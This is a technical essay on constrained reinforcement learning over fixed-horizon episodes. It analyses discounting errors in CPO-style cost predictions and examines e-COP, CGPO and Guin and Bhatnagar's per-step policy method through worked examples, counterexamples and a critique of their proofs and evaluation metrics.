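Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping when a time limit truncates an episode, which suits a patrol robot with a limit on its long-run rate of collisions. If the limit instead applies to the total cost of 200 steps, the correct future cost at step 200 is zero. Benchmark designers may cut off a continuing task after 1,000 steps and still judge policies by the total cost of those steps. In that case, the reward network may need to bootstrap at the time limit while the cost network uses a future cost of zero.

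Setting γ to 1 and the final value to zero removes the discounting error, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) is then undefined. The algorithm instead uses the fixed-horizon lemma and multiplies the average advantage per step by H. Advantage estimates also become noisier, because they can include random costs from the whole remaining episode. This noise is the main practical reason for keeping γ below 1.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) needs attention even when γ is below 1. PPO-style code weights all collected steps equally, although the discounted identity gives step t a weight of $\gamma^t$. With γ = 0.99, equal weights raise the prediction in the last column from 26.2 to 36.2, because discounting then applies only to the delay between an action and its cost. But an average over steps must be multiplied by the number of steps, H, to give an episodic total. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, which happens to equal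 H in this example, but using it in a 1,000-step episode would make the predicted change ten times too small.

### Rescaling the limit

A designer can also convert the limit instead of the prediction. If the expected cost is the same at every step, an episodic limit d corresponds to a discounted limit of

$$d^{\gamma}=d\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{H(1-\gamma)}$$

With d = 25 and γ = 0.99, the discounted limit is about 10.8 for a 200-step episode and 2.5 for a 1,000-step episode. The algorithm must then compare this limit with the discounted cost. Comparing it with the undiscounted cost would allow the robot 10.8 unsafe steps in a 200-step episode instead of 25.

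Rescaling gives both terms of the prediction the same units, but it can't correct for the timing of costs because the formula assumes they are spread evenly. Under the rescaled limit for 200 steps, a robot could spend either the first 11 or the last 58 steps in a hazard zone, although the designer meant to allow 25 in either case. Training can lead the robot to postpone its visit to the hazard zone, which reduces the discounted cost without making the episode any safer.

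### Giving the networks the time step

In OmniSafe's documented implementation of Achiam and colleagues' CPO, the policy and value networks take the state as input, so they receive the time only if the environment includes it in the observation. A designer can add the remaining time to the inputs of the value networks alone or to those of the policy as well, and these two changes fix different problems.

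A cost network that doesn't take the time as an input makes some advantage estimates wrong. If the algorithm uses all the costs observed up to the end of the episode, it uses the network only as a baseline to subtract. An error in the baseline adds noise but doesn't change the average policy gradient, because the error is the same for every action. If the algorithm bootstraps partway through the episode, the network's errors become part of the targets and can also change the average gradient.

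Baseline errors can still distort a cost prediction. The old policy's average cost advantage should be zero, but an inaccurate network can make it positive or negative, so the formula predicts a change in cost even for an unchanged policy. The line search in OmniSafe's CPO subtracts the old policy's surrogate cost from the new policy's, which removes this constant error but not errors that differ between actions.

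If only the cost network receives the time step, the policy cannot act differently near the end of an episode. Dai and colleagues use this setup, giving the time step to their value networks but defining the constrained problem over stationary policies. As in the four-step task, such a policy may earn less reward than the cost limit allows, however accurate the cost predictions are.

Time inputs also conflict with bootstrapping at the time limit. Bootstrapping there requires the network's estimate for a state with no steps left, but training provides no targets for such states, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

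### How the e-COP baselines were adapted

The experiments in *e-COP* compare an episodic algorithm with discounted baselines, so the result depends partly on these choices. Agnihotri and colleagues used episodes of 200 steps and state that, for each algorithm, they report performance with the discount factor that worked best. Their list of settings gives these values:

| Discount factor | Algorithms | Weight of a cost 100 steps after the action |
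|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | PDO, an earlier Lagrangian method | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | APPO, IPO, P3O, CPO, PCPO and a Lagrangian trust-region method | 0.37 |
| 0.995 | FOCOPS and PPO with PID control | 0.61 |

Choosing the best discount factor for each baseline favors the baselines, but the comparison is hard to reproduce because Agnihotri and colleagues don't say which values they tried, or whether "best" meant the highest return, the lowest violation or some combination. The list of settings has one value per algorithm, which suggests that they didn't choose a separate value for each task, but the paper doesn't confirm this. PPO-Lagrangian appears in the results but not in the list.

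Agnihotri and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled the limits, gave the baselines the time step, or bootstrapped at step 200, all of which affect episodic cost. They list 300 steps per training epoch, or one and a half episodes, so how they handled unfinished episodes could matter too. If the baselines bootstrapped at the time limit, some of e-COP's advantage could come from a flaw in the baselines that a small change would fix.

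The code is another source of uncertainty. Agnihotri and colleagues write that they ran all experiments in OmniSafe, but also that they implemented e-COP and FOCOPS on Safety Gym's code base "to be fair in comparison". They don't reconcile the two statements.

The amount of training data is also unclear. Each training run had 500 episodes, which would be only 100,000 steps if each episode were a single trajectory. But their algorithm collects a set of trajectories in each numbered episode, and they don't say how many. This affects how often, and how accurately, each baseline could measure its cost and correct it.

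### How an unsafe update passes the check

Wrong weights matter because an algorithm such as CPO uses them to decide whether an update is safe. Suppose that at the start of a 200-step episode, a robot can choose a higher-reward route that puts it in a hazard zone for the last 50 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. If it chooses this route with probability p, its expected episodic cost is 50p, so under a limit of 25, p can be at most 0.5.

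With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of those 50 steps is only about 8.7. If p is currently 0.2, the measured cost is 10. An update that raises p to 0.8 has a predicted cost of 10 + 0.6 × 8.7 = 15.2, well under the limit, but the true cost is 40. Even always choosing the route would have a predicted cost of only 17, so the cost check would accept any value of p.

The measured current cost is correct here, and so are the state probabilities, since the robot makes its only decision at the start. The error comes entirely from the low weight on late costs. A trust region would normally prevent such a large change in one update, but it would only limit the error without correcting the weight.

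When predictions are too high, an update can leave an unsafe policy over its limit. In the earlier example of the robot that moves towards a hazard, bootstrapping with γ = 0.99 doubled the predicted change in cost. If a policy with the same error is 10 over its limit, an update predicted to reduce its cost by 10 reduces it by only 5, so the next policy is still 5 over the limit.

### The estimation experiment

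The relative errors above 1 that Dai and colleagues found come from a task in which an agent moves along a line by up to 0.2 per step for 100 steps. The cost at position x is

$$c(x)=\left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^2+0.1+0.1\sin\left(\frac{8x}{\pi}\right)$$

and the episodic cost must stay below 8. The reward has the same form. Every update changed the policy's parameters by a total length of 0.01, so differences in step size couldn't affect the comparison. After each update, they compared the predicted cost with the actual cost:

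$$\text{relative error}=\frac{|J_C(\pi')-\hat J_C(\pi')|}{|J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)|}$$

They averaged over 100 repetitions at each of four stages of training. Predicting no change in cost gives a relative error of exactly 1, so an advantage-based prediction with an error above 1 was less accurate than assuming the cost would stay the same. Estimates based on the gradient through the simulator had much smaller errors.

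The experiment is strong evidence that advantage-based predictions can fail in a very simple task, but weaker evidence that discounting is the cause. Dai and colleagues don't state the discount factor, which can have a large effect. For the robot that moves 1 centimetre per step, changing γ from 0.99 to 0.995 while bootstrapping raises the relative error from 1 to about 7. The predictions also depend on a learned value network and a limited sample of actions.

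Another of their tests shows how much sampling noise alone can matter. In the same environment, they predicted changes in cost with an ordinary policy gradient that used the total undiscounted cost of each run, so discounting can't explain the prediction errors. For the smallest updates, the average relative error was about 0.34 for one-step runs, 3.1 for 10 steps and 36 for 100 steps.

Dai and colleagues attribute the errors partly to a failure to capture how a policy change affects the states visited later. But the ordinary policy gradient accounts for this effect on average, through the costs of those later states, so noise is a more likely explanation. The estimate is especially noisy because it multiplies every action's term by the cost of the whole run, including costs incurred before the action, and subtracts no baseline. Advantage-based estimates reduce this noise but don't eliminate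 it. Separating the two causes would require varying γ while keeping the estimator and the data fixed.

### Can measurement correct the error?

The usual adaptation arguably doesn't need to predict cost accurately when updates are small and frequent and violations during training are acceptable, as they often are in a simulator. The algorithm measures the true episodic cost again before each update, so if the last update increased the cost too much, the next one can reduce it.

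In the example with the hazardous route, suppose the trust region lets p change by at most 0.05 per update, and p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in six updates. The measured cost is then 25, and the algorithm rejects any further increase in p because even the small predicted rise in cost would exceed the limit. Remeasuring the cost after each update has prevented the jump to 40.

Suppose the policy instead reaches p = 0.48, where the cost is 24. CPO predicts that another full step will raise the cost by only 0.44, so it takes the step, and the true cost rises to 26.5. The policy is now 1.5 over the limit, but the largest predicted reduction is again 0.44. Because this is too small to bring the predicted cost back to the limit, CPO takes a full recovery step back to p = 0.48, and the cost keeps alternating between 24 and 26.5. With the correct slope of 50, CPO would have raised p by 0.02 and stayed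 at the limit.

Measurement can correct the average cost and still leave the algorithm with the wrong policy. Suppose the robot chooses between three routes at the start of a 200-step episode, and receives any reward immediately:

| Route | Reward | Episodic cost | Discounted cost, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the first 25 steps | 20 | 25 | 22.2 |
| Hazard in the last 25 steps | 10 | 25 | 3.8 |
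| No hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 12.5, the best policy takes the first route half the time and the safe route otherwise, for a return of 10. A Lagrangian method with discounted advantages favors the first route while λ is below about 0.54, the second while λ is between about 0.54 and 2.6, and the safe route above that. Both hazardous routes have a measured cost of 25, so λ keeps rising until it is near 2.6, where the policy alternates between the second route and the safe one. The average cost then meets the limit of 12.5, but the average return is only 5. Changing λ scales all costs equally, so it can't correct the relative weights of early and late costs.

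Measurement reveals a violation only after it has happened, which is too late when a single violation is unacceptable, for instance on a real robot working near people. The policy produced by the final update also goes unmeasured until it is used, unless someone tests it first.

Even an algorithm with accurate cost gradients can respond too slowly. Dai and colleagues tested SHAC-Lag, which combines gradients through the simulator with a Lagrangian method, and counted how many updates near the limit ended in a violation, allowing a small margin. On the four tasks, 46%, 51%, 66% and 58% did. For CPO, which uses the less accurate advantage-based predictions, the shares were 6%, 31% and 25% on the three tasks with a result. They attribute the oscillation in SHAC-Lag to the multiplier's delayed response. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the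 delay, but it shows that accurate gradients alone were not enough to prevent violations.

Long training doesn't guarantee that the final average is correct either. Tetteh and Fleming tested trained policies for 100 episodes per run on a task in which a simple robot drives to goals. PPO-Lagrangian, two other Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS had mean costs between 47 and 55, about twice the limit of 25. CPO's mean cost was 19, but it earned very little reward. Discounting is only one possible cause of these results. For example, the robot always took the policy's average action in the tests, while policies of this kind normally sample actions randomly during training. A multiplier that controls the cost of the random policy doesn't necessarily control the cost of the deterministic one.

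To test the cost network directly, researchers could train the same algorithm with and without discounting, and with and without the time step as an input, while keeping everything else fixed. Dai and colleagues changed the gradient estimate and the update rule as well as the value network. Tetteh and Fleming added the unused share of the cost limit to the state, but this doesn't give the number of steps left, and their value functions still used discounted targets. Pardo and colleagues isolated the effect of a time input, but only in tasks without cost limits. These studies don't show how much of the problem a designer could solve by changing only the cost network.

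## Algorithms derived for a fixed horizon

Researchers can derive an algorithm directly from the undiscounted cost of an episode instead of adapting a discounted one. e-COP uses sampled advantages, as PPO does, but with a separate advantage function for each step. Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO) differentiates through a simulator to calculate how an episode's cost will change. In *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Guin and Bhatnagar (2022) train a separate policy for every step.

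### The ideal form of e-COP

e-COP stands for Episodic Constrained Optimization of Policies. Agnihotri and colleagues first describe an ideal version, Algorithm 1, and then simplify it into a practical one. Algorithm 1 runs the current policy π, estimates its reward and cost advantages at every step, and builds a new policy π′ backwards from the last step. At step t, it looks for the action probabilities $\pi'_t$ that solve

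$$\max_{\pi'_t}\ \sum_{u=t}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_u^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'_u}\left[A_u^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+\sum_{u=t}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_u^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'_u}\left[A_{C,u}^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\le d$$

These predictions are exact if the advantages are exact, by the finite-horizon policy difference lemma. When the algorithm reaches step t, it has already updated the action probabilities at later steps. Earlier steps still use the old probabilities, under which the advantages average to zero, so the sum from step t onwards gives the whole change in return or cost.

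If there is no cost limit and the current policy can reach every state, one backward pass finds an optimal policy, as backward induction does. Agnihotri and colleagues note that the lemma doesn't require an algorithm to work backwards, but both of theirs do. They call Algorithm 1 "an exact principled solution to the constrained episodic MDP" and simplify it only because its subproblems are intractable.

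### A two-step test

Algorithm 1 can miss the constrained optimum, as it does in the following two-step task, which is not from the paper. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action, with no reward or cost, and a risky action with a cost of 1. The risky action earns 5 at the first step and 1 at the second. The limit on expected episodic cost is 1, so the best policy takes the risky action only at the first step and earns 5.

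Suppose the current policy always chooses the safe action. The backward pass begins with the late step, where the risky action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1. The whole allowance is still available, so the algorithm chooses the risky action. At the early step, the risky action would earn 5, but it would raise the total cost to 2, so the algorithm must choose the safe action. The new policy has a return of 1.

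Further passes don't improve the policy, because giving up the risky action at the late step would lower the return, and the early step still has no allowance left. Every policy that uses the full allowance is a fixed point, however badly it divides the risk between the two steps.

The result depends on the starting policy:

| Starting actions (early, late) | New late action | New early action | Return | Cost |
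|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | Risky | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Risky, risky | Safe | Risky | 5 | 1 |

In the second row, the policy starts over the limit, and the backward pass removes the violation at the late step, which happens to be the right place. If the two rewards were swapped, the same start would give a return of 1 when 5 is possible.

This happens because the two steps share one allowance but the algorithm chooses their actions one at a time. Choosing both actions together would solve the task. So would using a single multiplier λ for the whole episode, because any λ between 1 and 5 makes the risky action worthwhile at the early step but not at the late one.

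The example shows that the ideal version of e-COP is not an exact solution of the constrained problem, so proving that the practical version matches it would not show that the practical version solves the problem exactly. The example doesn't cover the practical algorithm itself, which uses shared parameters and soft penalties.

### Penalty and damping

To make the algorithm practical, Agnihotri and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty on the predicted excess cost

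$$\Psi_t=J_C(\pi)-d+\sum_{u=t}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_u\,A_{C,u}^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

where $\rho_u$ is the importance ratio at step u. Their first version subtracts $\lambda_t\max(0,\Psi_t)$ from the reward objective. This is the penalty used in P3O, with a sum over steps in place of a discounted average.

Two of the contrasts Agnihotri and colleagues draw with P3O are wrong. They write that P3O requires arbitrarily large penalty factors, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a finite factor is enough, though a larger factor increases the worst-case error from using the old policy's states. Agnihotri and colleagues also list PPO and P3O among the algorithms that invert a Hessian matrix, but neither does.

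The penalty is zero until the predicted cost reaches the limit and then rises abruptly. To smooth this transition, e-COP adds quadratic damping. It first turns the inequality $\Psi_t\le 0$ into an equation with a slack variable $x\ge 0$, which represents the unused allowance, so that $\Psi_t+x=0$. It then penalises departures from this equation by

$$\lambda_t(\Psi_t+x)+\frac{\beta}{2}(\Psi_t+x)^2$$

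where β is the damping factor. For a given policy, the slack that minimises this expression is $\max(0,\,-\Psi_t-\lambda_t/\beta)$. Substituting that value removes x and leaves

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\max\left(0,\ \Psi_t+\frac{\lambda_t}{\beta}\right)^2-\frac{\lambda_t^2}{\beta^2}\right]$$

This is the same formula as in APPO, with β in place of σ, so e-COP's damping is not specific to episodes. The fixed horizon changes the prediction inside the formula.

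Damping helps in the earlier one-step example, where action A has reward 1 and cost 0, action B has reward 3 and cost 2, and the limit is 1. With an ordinary Lagrangian and a multiplier λ that starts at 0.9, the policy alternates between always choosing A and always choosing B. With damping and β = 5, the best response at λ = 0.9 is a mixture with cost 1.02. The multiplier then rises by 5 × 0.02 to 1, where the only best response is to choose A and B with equal probability. This is the constrained optimum, so λ stops changing.

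### Updating the multiplier and the damping factor

After each batch of episodes, e-COP changes the multiplier by β times the excess cost of the policy that it has just run:

$$\lambda_t\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda_t+\beta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\right)$$

Agnihotri and colleagues write the update with $\Psi_t$, but the sum in $\Psi_t$ vanishes when the old and new policies are the same. All steps therefore receive the same update, so multipliers that start equal stay equal.

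With β = 5, a limit of 10 and a measured cost of 12, λ rises by 5 × 2 = 10. If it was zero before, λ/β is now 2, so the damped penalty starts to rise at a predicted cost of 8, two units below the limit. The next table shows how much each penalty rises per unit of predicted cost when λ = 10:

| Predicted cost | Without damping | With damping | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
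| 11 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 12 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The last column differs because the final loss includes both the original penalty and the damped one, so it counts λ twice above the limit. The slope of the loss jumps from 10 to 20 when the cost reaches 10, which restores some of the abruptness that the damping was meant to remove.

Like σ in APPO, β sets both the strength of the damping and the size of the multiplier's steps, so a larger β also makes the multiplier λ more sensitive to noise in the measured cost. In the earlier example with 20 episodes, the standard error of the measured cost was 4.5. With β = 5, an error of that size would move λ by more than 20.

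Agnihotri and colleagues don't leave β fixed. With one constraint, they multiply it by a constant above 1, up to a maximum, whenever

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\max\left(J_C(\pi)-d,\ -\frac{\lambda_t}{\beta}\right)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\beta}\max_t\lambda_t$$

This rule triggers easily. In a 200-step episode with λ = 10 at every step and β = 5, the right side is 2, so an average cost 0.01 over the limit is enough to trigger it. The condition also holds when every multiplier is zero and the policy is within its limit, because both sides are zero. Since no rule lowers β again, it will tend to climb to its maximum, which may therefore matter more than its starting value.

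### One network or many

The practical algorithm also works backwards through the episode. It starts the update for step t from the parameters it has just computed for step t + 1:

$$\theta_t\leftarrow\theta_{t+1}-\alpha\nabla_\theta\tilde{\mathcal L}_t(\theta)$$

Here α is the learning rate and $\tilde{\mathcal L}_t$ is the final loss from step t to the end of the episode. Each step has its own parameters in this notation, but Agnihotri and colleagues describe the policies in their experiments only as small networks with two hidden layers. They don't say whether each step had its own network, or whether the policy and value networks received the time step as an input.

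If the same network is used at every step without the time step as an input, the policy is stationary. But one of the main reasons given for developing a separate algorithm for episodic tasks is that their optimal policies depend on the time step.

Sharing a network would also change the weights of the steps, because the last step's term appears in all H losses and the first step's in only one. In a 200-step episode, the last step would have about 200 times the influence of the first, although the lemma weights them equally. This would matter little if the network could represent a different policy for each step, because the extra weight applies to both the reward and the cost of that step. If it has to use the same policy throughout the episode, late rewards and costs would dominate, which is the opposite of the bias from discounting.

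### Clipping and a sign in the printed loss

The last two simplifications come from PPO: e-COP uses the states in the old policy's data and clips the importance ratios.

With rewards, the cautious estimate is the lower of the clipped and unclipped terms. With costs, it is the higher of the two:

$$\max\left(\rho A_C,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_C\right)$$

Suppose an action has a cost advantage of 10, and an update multiplies its probability by 0.7. With ε = 0.2, the unclipped term is 7 and the clipped term is 8. The maximum is 8, so reducing the probability below 0.8 times its old value doesn't lower the maximum any further. If the update multiplies the probability by 1.5, the terms are 15 and 12, and the maximum is the unclipped 15.

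Zhang and colleagues use this maximum in P3O. The final loss in *e-COP*, its equation 8, instead has

$$-\min\left(\rho A_C,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_C\right)$$

This form is correct for a reward in a loss that the algorithm minimises, but it has the wrong sign for a cost. Suppose a policy takes an action with cost 20 half the time and an action with cost 0 otherwise, so its expected cost is 10. Raising the probability of the first action to 0.55 raises the expected cost to 11. The cost advantages are 10 and −10 and the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, so P3O's formula correctly predicts a change of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1. The printed formula predicts a change of −1, so a penalty based on it would encourage the action with cost 20.

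The printed sign is probably a misprint. The cost advantage has the correct sign in Agnihotri and colleagues' earlier equations and in Belouadah and colleagues' version of P3O's penalty. e-COP's agents also kept their average costs within their limits, which would be hard to explain if training had rewarded higher costs. But anyone who implements e-COP from the paper has to correct the sign.

### What the equivalence theorem covers

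Agnihotri and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.3, their main guarantee, that within one update the problem with a hard limit and the damped problem have the same solutions when λ and β are large enough. From this they conclude that repeatedly solving the damped problem leads to the best feasible policy.

The condition on λ is a problem because a multiplier above the best value makes the policy too cautious. In the one-step example with β = 5, the best multiplier is 1. If λ is fixed at 3, the damped objective is highest for a mixture with a cost of 0.6 and a return of 1.6, although the limit allows a cost of 1 and a return of 2.

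The mistake enters the proof when it treats two penalties as equivalent. One of them is

$$\lambda\max(0,\Psi)+\frac{\beta}{2}\max(0,\Psi)^2$$

This penalty equals the damped one when the cost is above the limit but is zero below it, where the damped penalty still rewards reductions in cost. A large fixed λ is harmless with this penalty, as in P3O, but not with the damped one.

The equivalence does hold in this example if λ is 1, the value that solves the dual problem. Another part of the proof supports such a result more generally for large β. It relies on second-derivative conditions at the solution, which guarantee a local optimum but don't rule out a better one elsewhere.

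Even a full equivalence wouldn't justify the conclusion about the best feasible policy, because the theorem's hard-limit problem is the one Algorithm 1 solves at each step. In the two-step task, exact solutions to these problems leave the return at 1 indefinitely. The theorem also doesn't cover the final simplifications, since it uses the new policy's state distribution and has no clipping. The paper doesn't prove that the sequence of policies converges.

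### A separate policy for each step

Guin and Bhatnagar have a more direct way to represent time-dependent policies. They give each step its own policy parameters $\theta_t$ and its own linear value estimate $V_t$. After every episode, their method calculates an error for each step,

$$\delta_t=r_t-\lambda c_t+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-V_t(s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the step. It uses this error to correct the value estimate and to change the policy:

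$$\theta_t\leftarrow\theta_t+b_n\,\delta_t\,\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t|s_t)$$

Here $b_n$ is the learning rate in episode n. If the reward minus the cost exceeds what the value estimates predicted, the action becomes more probable.

A second set of value estimates predicts the remaining cost minus the limit. At the start of the episode, this prediction estimates the policy's total excess cost, and the method raises λ in proportion to it. Guin and Bhatnagar use the opposite sign for λ, which does not change the method.

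The value estimates have the highest learning rate, the policies a lower one, and the multiplier λ the lowest, and the ratio of each slower rate to the next faster one shrinks to zero over training. The value estimates can therefore keep up with the policies, and the policies have almost settled by the time λ changes noticeably. This separation helps with a convergence proof, but it makes λ slow to react to a violation.

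In the two-step task, the method should find the optimum because one multiplier applies to the whole episode. At λ = 0, the policy takes both risky actions, for a total cost of 2, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the late risky action is no longer worth its cost. The policy then takes only the early risky action, its cost matches the limit, and λ stops rising.

Guin and Bhatnagar state that the method converges with probability 1 to a constrained optimum. They assume finitely many states and actions. Proofs of this kind normally show convergence to a point where the gradient vanishes, which may be only a local optimum.

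The number of parameters is a serious drawback in long episodes. In a 200-step task, a policy network with 10,000 parameters would become 200 networks with 2 million parameters in total. Each network would learn from only one state per episode, and nothing learned at step 80 would help at step 81. Adding the time to the input of a single network lets it use what it learns at one step at neighbouring steps. Guin and Bhatnagar tested their method on a small grid world and suggest that others could build neural-network versions of it.

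### Gradients through a simulator

e-COP and Guin and Bhatnagar's method both learn from sampled actions. CGPO, by Dai and colleagues, instead needs a simulator that computes the next state by a differentiable formula, $s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t)$. The chain rule can then trace how a small change in the policy's parameters affects each action, the states that follow, and their costs. This gives the slope b of the whole episodic cost. If x is the change in the parameters θ, the predicted cost is

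$$\hat J_C(\theta+x)=J_C(\theta)+b^{\top}x$$

The prediction needs no discount factor or importance ratios, and it accounts for changes in which states the policy visits. In the earlier example, a robot moves towards a hazard for 100 steps, with a cost at each step equal to the distance moved so far. If it moves v metres per step, its episodic cost is 4,950v. The slope is 4,950, so the predicted cost of raising v from 0 to 0.01 is 49.5, which is exact. The discounted predictions for the same change ranged from 3.7 to 9,990.

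The prediction is exact here because the cost is linear in v. In general, Dai and colleagues bound the error by

$$\left|\hat J_C(\theta+x)-J_C(\theta+x)\right|\le\frac12\,\varepsilon\,\|x\|^2$$

where ε is the largest curvature of the cost between the old and new parameters. Suppose the cost of each step is the square of the distance, so that the episodic cost is 328,350v². Raising v from 0.010 to 0.011 has a predicted increase of 6.57 and a true increase of 6.90. Raising it to 0.012 has a predicted increase of 13.13 and a true increase of 14.45. Doubling the step makes the error four times as large, about 1.31 instead of 0.33.

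CGPO therefore limits the length of each step to $\sqrt{\delta}$. Each update solves the same linearised problem as CPO's, with ordinary distance in place of KL divergence. No step of this length can change the predicted cost by more than $\sqrt{\delta}\,\|b\|$, which leads to three cases, where g is the slope of the return:

| Current cost | Update |
|---|---|
| Over the limit by more than $\sqrt{\delta}\,\lVert b\rVert$ | Reduce cost as fast as possible: $x=-\sqrt{\delta}\,b/\lVert b\rVert$ |
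| Under the limit by more than $\sqrt{\delta}\,\lVert b\rVert$ | Raise return as fast as possible: $x=\sqrt{\delta}\,g/\lVert g\rVert$ |
| Anywhere in between | Solve the constrained problem with two multipliers |

With g = (3, 4), b = (5, 0) and a maximum length of 0.2, CGPO would take the same steps as CPO in the earlier example. The improvement comes from more accurate slopes, not from handling the constraint differently.

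If some step within the trust region meets the predicted limit, the new policy's true cost is at most $d+\tfrac12\varepsilon\delta$. This bound has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but its curvature term can also grow quickly with the horizon. In the squared-distance example, lengthening the episode from 100 to 200 steps makes $\varepsilon$ about eight times as large. The bound assumes exact slopes and an exact measurement of the current cost.

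### Adapting the step length

Because ε is hard to calculate, CGPO adjusts the step length by checking its past predictions with two ratios. The first is the actual change in return divided by the predicted change. The second is the new policy's distance from the cost limit divided by the error in its predicted cost. CGPO shortens the next step if either ratio is too low and allows a longer one if both are high enough.

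Suppose the limit is 25, the predicted cost was 24.0 and the actual cost is 24.4. The distance from the limit is 0.6 and the error is 0.4, so the cost ratio is 1.5. If the actual cost is 24.9 and the error is still 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.25. The same error matters more near the limit, so the rule reduces the step size.

But the rule uses the distance in either direction. A policy with a cost of 30 and the same error has a ratio of 12.5, so CGPO may lengthen its steps after a large violation. Longer steps help reduce the cost quickly, but the ratio is the same for a safe margin and a violation of the same size. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, that very short steps can make learning inefficient.

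### Splitting an episode into windows

Tracing gradients through hundreds of steps can make them vanish or explode. Dai and colleagues' implementation therefore divides an episode into short windows, following an earlier method called Short-Horizon Actor-Critic. Within a window of h steps starting at $t_0$, it differentiates the actual costs. A value network, or critic, supplies the expected cost after the window:

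$$\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+h-1}c(s_t,a_t)+V_C(s_{t_0+h},\,t_0+h)$$

The critic receives the time step because the remaining cost depends on it. In the example where cost equals distance, moving the robot 1 metre closer to the hazard adds 90 to the remaining cost if 90 steps are left, but only 10 if 10 are left. Without the time step, the critic would have to predict the same increase in both cases.

The critic's slope matters as much as its value, because a critic with the wrong slope can send the policy in the wrong direction even if its average is right. Overestimating by 5 in every state doesn't change the policy gradient, since a constant has no slope. Training fits the critic's values to observed costs, so it controls the slope only indirectly.

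### The dependence on differentiability

Many simulators aren't differentiable, and contacts between objects can make gradients unreliable even in those that are. Dai and colleagues had to build their own constrained tasks in Brax, a differentiable physics engine, by adding position or velocity limits to four standard control tasks. CGPO's prediction errors were larger on the simulated robot HalfCheetah than in the simple task on a line, and Dai and colleagues attribute this to poorer differentiability.

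Dai and colleagues' alternative is a world model, a neural network trained to predict how the environment responds to actions. CGPO then differentiates through this network instead of the simulator. On two tasks without usable simulator gradients, this version improved the return while respecting the cost limit. It takes extra computation, and they describe the gradients from their small two-layer model as imprecise. The model's errors also add to the error in the predicted cost, and the bound above doesn't include this added error.

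The cost function also has to be differentiable, and many natural costs are not. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. A robot 3 centimetres outside the zone has a cost of 0, and the cost is still 0 if it moves 1 centimetre closer. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate how close the boundary is. A designer could replace the count with a smooth function of the distance to the zone, but the limit would no longer be on the number of unsafe steps. e-COP avoids this problem because it only compares the costs that follow different sampled actions.

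### Which algorithm was first?

Earlier theoretical work contradicts Agnihotri and colleagues' claim that e-COP is the first policy optimisation algorithm for episodic tasks. Guin and Bhatnagar's paper, which Agnihotri and colleagues don't cite, also predates e-COP by two years. It describes how to optimise parameterised policies for a fixed horizon under limits on expected total cost. Guin and Bhatnagar also overstate their priority when they write that others had studied constrained reinforcement learning only with an infinite horizon, since *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* studied a finite horizon two years before their paper.

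Even among deep reinforcement learning algorithms, e-COP may not have been the first. Dai and colleagues, who cite Guin and Bhatnagar's work as non-deep, describe CGPO as the first deep algorithm that can effectively handle finite-horizon constraints. They presented it at ICML in July 2024, and e-COP followed at NeurIPS in December. Neither paper cites the other, so the two groups may well have worked independently.

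Agnihotri still described e-COP in 2025 as "the first policy optimization framework specifically tailored for finite-horizon CMDPs". A narrower, more plausible claim is that e-COP was the first PPO-style deep algorithm to use undiscounted, step-by-step cost advantages for constrained episodes without needing a differentiable simulator.

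## Comparing algorithms on return and constraint violation

Agnihotri et al. and Dai et al. both report that an algorithm derived for a fixed horizon outperforms discounted ones. Each claim depends on both return and cost, and which algorithm does better can change with how researchers measure and combine them.

### Measures of return and cost

The final return is the policy's average undiscounted return at the end of training, and the final cost is its average episodic cost at that point. The cost rate is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. The violation share is the proportion of updates that leave the policy over the cost limit.

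These measures can rank algorithms differently. Suppose two algorithms each make ten updates in a task with 200-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. Algorithm A's policies have costs of 60, 50, 40 and 30, followed by six at 24. Algorithm B's costs alternate between 26 and 24, ending at 24.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 24 | 24 |
| Cost rate per step | 0.162 | 0.125 |
| Violation share | 40% | 50% |
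| Total excess over the limit | 80 | 5 |

B breaks the limit more often, but A breaks it by much more and has a 30% higher cost rate. If training happens in a simulator, the designer may care only about the final cost. On a physical robot, every unit of training cost is a real event, such as a collision, so the cost rate matters too.

### Why return can't rank an infeasible policy

Return is a fair way to compare two feasible policies. A policy that exceeds the constraint limit solves an easier problem, so its return isn't comparable with a feasible policy's.

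Ranking algorithms by return alone can favor one that violates the cost limit. In AntReach, a task in the e-COP experiments, a four-legged robot approaches a goal among obstacles, with a cost limit of 25. CPO had a higher return than e-COP (102.3 versus 70.8), but its average cost was 35.1, 40% over the limit, while e-COP's was 24.2.

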